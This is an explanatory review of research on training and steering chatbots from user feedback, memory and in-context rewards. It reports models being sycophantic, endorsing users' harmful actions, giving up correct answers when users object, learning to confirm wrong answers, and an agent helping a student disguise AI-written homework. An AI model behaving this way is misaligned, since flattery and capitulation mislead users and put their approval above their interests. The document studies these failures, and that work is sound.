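In their example, a user asks what word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers "wood", treating the question as one about sound. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the software saves the question and the explanation in a memory. When a user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software searches the memory for a similar question and finds the earlier one. It adds the saved explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

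This works only if the user can spot the mistake. Madaan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 output its interpretation along with its answer ("the homophone of good is"), so that a user who doesn't know the right answer can still correct the interpretation. To get the model to use the feedback, they also put examples in the prompt in which the answer follows an attached clarification. A final component lets the system ignore irrelevant saved feedback.

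The scheme assumes that similar questions lead to similar mistakes. This is reasonable for questions about synonyms but less so for personal advice, since two quarrels between sisters can look alike in a search yet call for opposite responses.

Madaan and colleagues tested the memory on word relations, scrambled words and two sets of ethical judgements, and report that accuracy rose substantially on all four as corrections accumulated. The users were simulated, and when GPT-3 made a mistake they gave feedback taken from the dataset's annotations. The experiment shows that a fixed model can use accurate corrections. But a real user who says "yes, you're right" may be wrong, and software that saves the exchange as a success will retrieve it for the next family quarrel whether or not waiting helped.

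Consumer chatbots now keep a looser kind of memory. Most can carry details about a user from one session to the next, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemini can draw on a person's search history, and Meta's AI app can draw on activity from Facebook and Instagram. Companies disclose little about how they select these details or present them to the model.

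### More context, more agreement

Jain and colleagues studied how such context affects whether a model disagrees with its user. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, ended each with some version of "Was I wrong?", and gave them to five models.

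A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases that Jain and colleagues checked. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a participant's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the participant that a model had extracted from that history.

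| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The added text made several models more agreeable, in one case more than twice as agreeable, without any rewards for replies or changes to the weights.

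Knowing the user may not be the main cause of the rise in agreement. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's details. When they padded the prompt with unrelated conversations from a public dataset, matched in length to the real ones, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are the least reliable because that model produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the unrelated ones, which they excluded. For the two models they checked, how accurately the model could describe the participant's personality made no significant difference.

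The results for politics were different. Participants rated how closely short explanations of government policy matched their own views. Giving the model their history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could accurately infer a participant's politics. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate than when there was none.

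If agreement rises after a developer adds a memory of saved feedback, the feedback may have played no part in the rise, so a fair test needs a control prompt with the same amount of irrelevant text. The memory could also create a loop, in which a more agreeable chatbot collects more signs of assent and the memory saves them as successes. GPT 5.1's results show that a rise in agreement isn't inevitable. Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may behave better or worse than their simple version.

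### Putting the rewards in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. *In-context reinforcement learning* extends the idea to rewards. The prompt lists the model's earlier attempts at a task, each with a score, and the model tries again:

$$y_k \sim \pi_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid x,\ (y_1, r_1), \dots, (y_{k-1}, r_{k-1})\big).$$

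Here $x$ is the task, $y_k$ the $k$-th attempt and $r_k$ its reward. The weights $\theta$ are the same on every attempt, so any improvement has to come from the growing list of attempts and rewards. If this works, a developer could steer the model toward replies that users agree with by writing "Reward: 1" next to each reply that a user agreed with.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) claim in *Reward Is Enough* that feedback can steer a model's replies while its weights stay fixed. Their prompts contain the past attempts, the scores and a short instruction. In the version that did best on the Game of 24, they alternately tell the model to try something completely different from all earlier attempts and to produce something that will score higher.

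In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a hundred such problems and 50 attempts at each. The reward was GPT-4.1's own estimate, after each step, of whether 24 could still be reached. It solved 90% of the problems at least once. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct one, it solved 49%. Two methods in which the model criticizes its own work in words reached 47% and 44%.

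Song and colleagues found a similar advantage in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments with a top score of 100. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 when the prompt included the rewards and 75 when the attempts were independent. Performance dropped when they left out the rewards, which they take as evidence that the model is doing reinforcement learning as it generates text.

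### Does the model use the scores?

When a model improves after seeing a list of scored attempts, either the attempts or the scores could cause the improvement. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated the two effects by altering the scores. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes. Most of the work used Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

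Kwon and colleagues tested four versions of the list: one with the true scores, one with the scores reversed so that the best attempt had the worst score, one with random scores, and one with no scores. All four did better than independent attempts, by similar amounts. Reversed scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. The difference between true and random scores was not statistically significant on any benchmark, though with 40 tasks per benchmark the study could have missed a modest effect. On MBPP+, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points in favour of random scores to 10 points in favour of true ones.

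They also gave six models a fixed list of five attempts, so that only the scores differed between versions. Out of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over independent attempts. Another 133 improved, but random or reversed scores did at least as well as true ones. True scores did better than both in only 14 combinations.

To see what the model takes from the list, Kwon and colleagues measured how much more likely it becomes to write an attempt $y$ again when $y$ is in the list $M$:

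$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, M) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, M \setminus \{y\}),$$

averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in $y$. For the worst attempt in a list without scores, $\Delta$ was 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding a score changed this by at most 0.058, or 14% as much. The comparison is slightly unkind to the scores, since $\Delta$ was 0.360 with the true low score and 0.474 with a false high one, a difference of 27%. So the scores do push in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. They just push much less than the mere presence of the attempt.

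This makes failures hard to unlearn. Without the list, 16% of the model's programs happened to match one of the ten attempts. With the list and its true scores, 30.5% did. Marking every attempt as a total failure lowered the figure only to about 27%, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at 30%. An attempt's position in the list mattered more. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end, the share of programs that copied it rose from 3% to 13%.

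Lists of programs with their lines shuffled, or with a stray token that stopped them from running, helped about as much as lists of intact programs. When the attempts were at a different problem, the average score on MBPP fell to about half. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the general form of attempts at the task, as in ordinary in-context learning, where earlier research had found that wrong labels on the examples do surprisingly little damage.

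### Whether the two studies conflict

Both papers support the main practical result, that keeping a growing list of past attempts works better than starting afresh each time. They disagree about why, most sharply on ScienceWorld, the one benchmark they share. Song and colleagues report a drop in performance there without rewards, while Kwon and colleagues could not detect one.

Part of this may be due to how each group removed the rewards. In the comparison that Song and colleagues stress most, they removed the scores but also changed the instruction, telling the model to produce something different every time. They also tried setting every score to zero, but that marks each attempt as a failure, which is not the same as giving no score. They did not reverse the scores, which would be a sharper test because a learner that relies on rewards should then get worse. Kwon and colleagues report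 that even prompts telling the model to explore or exploit did not make the scores matter much.

The models differ too. Song and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas Kwon and colleagues mostly used Qwen-3.5-9B and say they did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. Song and colleagues also have a result that is harder to explain by imitation. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone, and rewarded overlap with the real wording. The papers had appeared after the model's training data ended, so the reward was its only information about which guesses were right. The overlap kept growing over 200 attempts, whereas it soon levelled off when the attempts were independent.

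On this evidence, small and mid-sized models mostly copy what is in their context, and calling that reinforcement learning overstates the effect of the scores. It is unclear whether very large models do the same. Reversing the scores on Song and colleagues' other tasks would show whether the scores caused the gains there.

Neither group used rewards from real users, but the results suggest what a developer should expect from a saved "yes". It may do very little as a number in the prompt. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", reversing the words did hurt performance, which fits the success of the verbal corrections in *MemPrompt*. Scores also helped when software used them to choose which attempts went into the prompt, with lists of the best attempts producing better results than lists of the worst. A chatbot that retrieves only exchanges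 in which the user agreed would be selecting examples in the same way, and it would imitate whatever those replies have in common.

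## Can a model be updated from nothing but the user's next message?

A correction saved in a prompt works only as long as the software keeps including it. The developer has to change the model's weights to make the correction last, and this usually takes ratings or comparisons of replies. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use the user's next message instead. They rely on in-context learning, since a model that has read a complaint can often write the reply it should have given. Training can then build that improvement into the weights.

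### Scoring the same reply twice

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, split logged conversations into triples. In each one, $x$ is the conversation up to and including a request, $y$ is the model's reply and $o$ is the user's next message. The model then calculates the probability of every token in $y$ twice. The first time, its prompt contains only $x$. The second time, the prompt also contains $o$, with a note that this is a future user message and should guide the answer. For the $i$-th token, call these probabilities $P_i^{\text{without}}$ and $P_i^{\text{with}}$. Their log-ratio is the token's *advantage*, which determines how far training pushes that token up or down:

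$$A_i = \log \frac{P_i^{\text{with}}}{P_i^{\text{without}}}.$$

Both probabilities take the earlier tokens of the reply as given, and the model writes nothing new at this stage. Training then moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log P_i^{\text{without}},$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards weights that make the token more likely. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

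In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". With the complaint in the prompt, "YES" is still a likely start, but a comma after it is now unlikely. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and that of the comma falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the advantages are about +0.07 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma. The update therefore barely changes "YES" and strongly discourages continuing after it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

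Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to match the probabilities of another, usually larger one. Here the teacher is the same model with the user's follow-up message in its prompt, so after training the model should answer new requests as if it had already received the complaint.

### What 14,000 conversations changed

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly used a subset of about 3% of it, chosen for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. This gave them 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 triples. They trained several open models, including two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and repeated the training for the larger Qwen3 model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

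| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | After training | Qwen3-8B | After training | After training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges the replies) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
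| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every benchmark. The smaller one gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost more than a tenth of its already low score on ArenaHard's maths and coding problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models use follow-ups less reliably. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and left the maths and coding score slightly below where it started, so part of the improvement came from how the conversations were selected.

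GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these logs, so the Qwen models learned from reactions to other models' replies. Imitating those replies doesn't explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it only to imitate them.

They also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person, using simulated users. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual summaries that were easy for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges it won more than 95%. Each update used 16 exchanges, so the model had been updated only about three times in the first 50. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

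Qwen3-8B, again playing the user, judged these comparisons and was told to consider style and ignore factual correctness. The result shows how quickly a model can learn to please someone, but not whether it stays accurate. Pleasing a user doesn't have to mean flattering them. Another simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the method can also train a model to leave it out.

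### Votes and hints

A user's follow-up can contain two kinds of information. "Thanks, looks good" is an *evaluative signal*, which indicates how well the reply went. "You should have checked the file first" also contains a *directive signal*, which indicates what to change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extract the two separately in *OpenClaw-RL*, working with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers.

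After each user reaction, a judge model votes +1, 0 or −1 on the reply several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for the whole reply. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reaction, it also condenses that correction into a short hint. The hint is added to the original prompt, and the model rescores its reply as in self-distillation, but with the hint in place of the user's raw message. The final update adds the two signals with equal weight. Votes are available after almost every reply but carry little information, while hints are rarer but provide a signal for each token.

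Bad hints can destabilize training by making the hinted model's predictions very different from the original's. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and pick the one that least changes the list of most likely next tokens. They also cap the magnitude of the log-ratio, at 1 in the tests with personal agents, so the comma in the example above would count as −1 instead of −3.

For those tests, another model, Qwen3-32B, played all the users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply met a user's wishes three sessions in a row. They compared training against two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store notes about the user without changing the model's weights.

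| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either alone. For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes. Training had an advantage only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because what the model learned from one helped with the others. Wang and colleagues also point out that notes, unlike trained weights, take up room in every later prompt.

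The simulated users' wishes were easy to check. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases like "well done!". Real users are less consistent and harder to satisfy with a formula. The student's case also shows that a system can do what a user asks without serving the user's interests, since getting better at hiding that an AI did the homework doesn't teach the student any arithmetic.

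### Rewriting the reply and remembering the user

Developers can also use the follow-up to make a better reply, which serves as a training example. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, did this at Meta with conversations from WildChat. They first had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. About 27% were first requests, 40% were new requests, 27% gave feedback while trying again, 5% repeated a request without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

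For the messages with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, rewrote its earlier reply to take the feedback into account. Each rewrite $y^+$ and original $y^-$ formed a pair. Jin and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reinforcement learning stage. It maximizes the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right).$$

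This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that a reply's score is how much more probable the reply has become since the start of training. The new variable $p$ is a *persona*, a summary of the user's preferences that a model writes from their past conversations.

The persona also lets the model learn from requests that received no feedback. In a second version of the method, the model drafts 64 replies, a reward model scores them given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the training pair.

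OpenAI's o3 compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user might. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and to 54.9% when the prompt included the persona. The second version won 51.3% without the persona and 52.5% with it. When ten people each judged 50 replies, the first version beat the original Llama 72.6% of the time and the second 74.0%.

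The users' feedback accounts for only part of this gain. When the model rewrote its replies from scratch without seeing the feedback, training on the rewrites still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the feedback itself contributed 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On general benchmarks, the personas made hardly any difference to the second version, which scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval with them and 77.0% without.

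Filtering mattered more than user feedback. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, partly to screen out harmful follow-ups, and removed other low-quality examples. Without these filters, user-guided rewrites gained 2.5 points on the o3 comparison instead of 23.4. Filtered rewrites made without user feedback gained far more than 2.5 points. A reward model usually learns from comparisons of replies, so these methods still depend on such judgements through the filter, even though they seem to do without them.

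### How much does the feedback add?

Liu and colleagues also tested conversational feedback as training data, with less encouraging results. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests where users had criticized the original, with or without the criticism in its prompt. The researchers then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per version. They also tried KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely without using what the user said. The table shows the results with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-turn questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

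| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies in randomly chosen conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to criticized requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies to criticized requests, using the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

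New replies that used the criticism gave the best results on the short questions but did much worse than the other new replies on the long ones, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow fully specified requests less closely. Random conversations worked at least as well as criticized ones on WildBench, so the criticism wasn't a reliable guide to what the model most needed to learn.

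In logs from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to get around the model's safety training. A system that reinforces praised replies would give these users' praise the same weight as anyone else's.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the usual evaluations hide the value of feedback. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good replies, each with a different kind of error, and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% without and 78% with. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. But a language model acting as judge tended to favour changes in style. When only the version written with feedback had dealt with a real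 user's complaint, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

This may explain some of Liu and colleagues' results, since language models also scored the replies in their study. The larger benefit for smaller models could also explain why feedback helped more in Jin and colleagues' study than in Liu and colleagues'. Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its own work, while Liu and colleagues used a stronger model that could often find a good answer by itself. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so their work doesn't show whether a better judge would have reversed the WildBench results. With real conversations, they also counted a problem as solved if the new reply did what the user had asked for. In the experiment with planted errors, the feedback was always right.

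### When the user is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model says Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney". The second prompt in self-distillation then contains a false claim and an instruction to use it as a guide. If this lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.60, the advantage is −0.46, and training makes the correct answer less likely for the next person who asks. This is an inference, since Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test such a case. They acknowledge that the method can't separate benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest that adding principles to the second prompt might help.

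Whether a model gives in like this depends on how it handles objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 open models at various stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only had their initial training on text, but every model that had since been trained as an assistant showed it. When the user named an alternative, as in "it's Sydney", most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

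More capable models may not solve the problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rounds of feedback and reconsideration increase sycophancy, and that stronger models sometimes drift further. But according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), pushback can lead a model to correct its own mistakes if it is allowed to reason before answering. Self-distillation rescores a finished reply without new reasoning, so it probably misses this benefit.

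A model can learn to agree too readily even from users who are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on examples in which users gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

Training on many users' conversations offers some protection against their mistakes. Individual slips partly cancel out over thousands of conversations because they point in different directions, but a common misconception pushes the model the same way every time. Personalization removes this protection because the model learns from one person's mistakes without other users' corrections to offset them.

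### Whose reward does self-distillation maximize?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust the method. Under assumptions that they call idealized, they interpret it as maximizing the interacting user's *latent reward*, $r(x,y)$, the value that the user places on a reply but never states. The first assumption is that users tend to send whatever message carries the most reward for them:

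$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y,o)},$$

with $r(x,y)$ as the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the messages the user might send. The second is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence, according to Bayes' rule. It would then multiply each reply's original probability by $p(o \mid x,y)$, the chance that this reply would draw that follow-up, and rescale the results to add up to one.

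It follows that the average advantage of a whole reply is

$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y), \qquad Z(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\,r(x,y,o)}\big].$$

A higher advantage doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward, because $Z$ depends on the reply. Adding the same amount to the reward of every message that could follow a reply raises both terms equally, so the advantage doesn't change. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reactions to this reply and the reactions to replies in general, so it measures how distinctive the reactions are. Suppose the model chooses equally often between a reply that draws thanks 90% of the time and complaints otherwise, and one that does the reverse. Both replies have an average advantage of 0.37, even though users like one and dislike the other.

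The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with how the method works in practice. The complaint "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after "YES, water is wet" than after "YES", so a model that followed Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable given the complaint. The method makes the long answer less probable because the real model treats the complaint as an instruction. The benchmark gains don't depend on the theory, but the theory doesn't guarantee that training will follow even what users want, let alone what is good for them.

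### Conversations that end

None of these methods can learn from a reply that the user doesn't respond to. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in their curated set because they consisted of one request and one reply. In the rest, the last reply has no follow-up either. Jin and colleagues found that 27% of user messages were first requests. Since every conversation has one first request and one last reply, at least about a quarter of all replies get no response. Jin and colleagues' persona-based version can still use the requests behind these replies, but only by having a reward model predict what the user would have liked.

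The replies that get an answer come disproportionately from conversations where something was missing. This is less of a handicap if a system should learn from objections. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, deliberately skip any reply that already seems satisfactory. They freeze the main model and train only small sets of added weights, one for each style of assistance, on critiques or simulated students' reactions. A satisfied "yes" causes no update in their scheme, whereas in *OpenClaw-RL* it would normally earn a vote of +1.

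Every version can miss bad advice when the user discovers the problem later, because the user may never tell the chatbot. If the sister in the quarrel is furious by the weekend, the user may complain to a friend or start a new conversation that the software never connects with the old one.

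## What does a user's agreement tell a system about the user's interests?

If the user came back on Monday and told the chatbot how things had gone with her sister, her report would be better evidence than her "yes". But it would still show only what she thought of the advice, not whether the advice was good for her, and people disagree about what "good for her" means.

### Three accounts of a user's interests

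On the first account, a user's interests are whatever she chooses now. The advice to wait therefore served her, because she liked it and followed it. Developers who adopt this account can observe choices, and they don't have to decide what adults ought to want. But the account implies that people can hardly ever choose against their own interests. Someone who takes the wrong tablet because of a misprinted label has chosen it, and it still does her no good.

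On the second account, the user's interests are what she would endorse later if she knew the relevant facts. Suppose her sister has been crying all day and takes the silence as proof that the relationship is over. If the user knew this, she would want to ring today and apologise. But nobody can observe what she would endorse if she knew more. What she does endorse later also depends on how things turn out. If she loses touch with her sister, she may get used to it and have no regrets.

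On the third account, the user's interests are whatever makes her life go better, whether or not she would ever agree. Suppose her sister keeps borrowing money and never pays it back. Even with all the facts, the user might prefer to apologise and carry on as before, because she hates quarrels. Someone who thinks a good life requires self-respect and some savings would tell her to ring her sister but stop lending her money. The danger is that somebody has to decide what a good life contains, and for a chatbot that would be the developer.

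The best reply to the same message is therefore different under each of the three accounts. A user's "yes" comes closest to measuring interests as the first account defines them. It is evidence about interests in the second sense only if the user already has the facts, and in the third sense only if people are good judges of their own lives.

Researchers need a standard they can apply to a transcript. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They consider a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really hers, or to actions that don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles, which they think each person has to discover for herself. This is close to the second account, and it rules out a developer's list of good values. On this view,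 relying on others isn't a harm in itself. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

### What users know and annotators don't

The usual alternative to the user's verdict is a paid annotator's verdict on a stranger's conversation. Users have the advantage of knowing what they meant, what they have already tried and what their sister is like. They also find out whether a recipe worked, and they have to live with the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data suggest that much feedback applies only to the person who gives it, so an annotator who applies general standards would miss a good part of it.

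The user also has the authority to decide whether to forgive her sister, and a panel of strangers would need a good reason to overrule that decision.

Users don't know everything about their own situation. They are the best judges of whether a tone suits them, but often poor judges of whether a dose of medicine is safe. When a user asks about a quarrel with their sister, they also have a stake in who was right. An annotator has no such stake, but knows less about the sister.

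### How much a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on this. Before the user reacts, there is some chance that the reply helped her, in whichever sense of "helped" one prefers. Her "yes" changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{helped} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{didn't help} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{helped})}{P(\text{didn't help})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{helped})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{didn't help})}.$$

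The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a "yes" indicates that the reply helped. If users agree with unhelpful replies as often as with helpful ones, the ratio is 1 and their agreement carries no information. The table shows three cases with invented figures, each starting from a 50% chance that the reply helped.

| Situation | "Yes" after a helpful reply | "Yes" after an unhelpful reply | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the reply helped, given a "yes" |
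|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can check the result | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| The user is polite | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Unhelpful replies flatter the user | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |

In the last case, a "yes" is evidence that the reply did not help, so collecting more yeses would strengthen the system's mistaken conclusion that it did.

Politeness pushes up both rates. Someone who finds the advice useless may still write "ok, thanks" to end the conversation. Praise of any kind is rare in logged conversations, so this probably happens less often than one might fear. But because sincere approval is rare too, even a few polite thanks are enough to dilute it.

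An existing belief makes agreement even less informative about the user's interests, because a user who had already decided to wait will agree with advice to wait whether or not it is good.

### Advice on real quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side. They first measured how often current chatbots do so. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. They used a language model to classify the replies, then calculated what share endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly took a position on it.

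The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions and 51% of the actions in the Reddit posts, which were chosen so that the forum itself had endorsed none. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. The chart's labels suggest that this means 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%. Reddit's verdicts reflect the norms of one community, but the result also held when Cheng and colleagues used paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline.

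In the main experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed the participant's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of them. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Agreeable minus critical chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
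|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of coming back with similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A system that used quality ratings or return visits as its reward would therefore learn to take the user's side. The preference is modest in any single case. If each group had 400 participants, the confidence interval implies that a randomly chosen participant with the agreeable chatbot would rate its replies higher than one with the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. But a learning system averages over thousands of ratings, so it can easily detect a consistent preference of that size.

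In two further experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects were larger than before. Compared with critical replies, agreeable ones raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about 2.1 and 1.6 points in the two experiments, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.3 and 1.0. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones.

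Many participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the adviser had a stronger effect on participants who saw it as more objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't make them less susceptible to it. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and users are unlikely to notice the omission.

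How far this shows harm depends on which account of interests we use. On the first, the agreeable chatbot served people better because they preferred it. On the second, the experiment can't settle the question, because it did not ask people again once they knew how the conflict had turned out. On the third, much depends on whether making up was a good idea. The forum had ruled against the person in the imagined quarrels, but nobody established who was right in the real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, that they steered participants towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

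The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether the agreeable version raised people's confidence or the critical one lowered it. The experiment measured people's intentions after one conversation, not what they went on to do. The firmest result is that ratings rose when the chatbot took the participant's side, although it had not established whether that side was right.

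### Ratings before and after regret

Most ratings also come too early to reflect the consequences of a response. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude drafted a message to a partner or relative, and the user sent it but later came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up for the draft would have been logged before the user sent the message.

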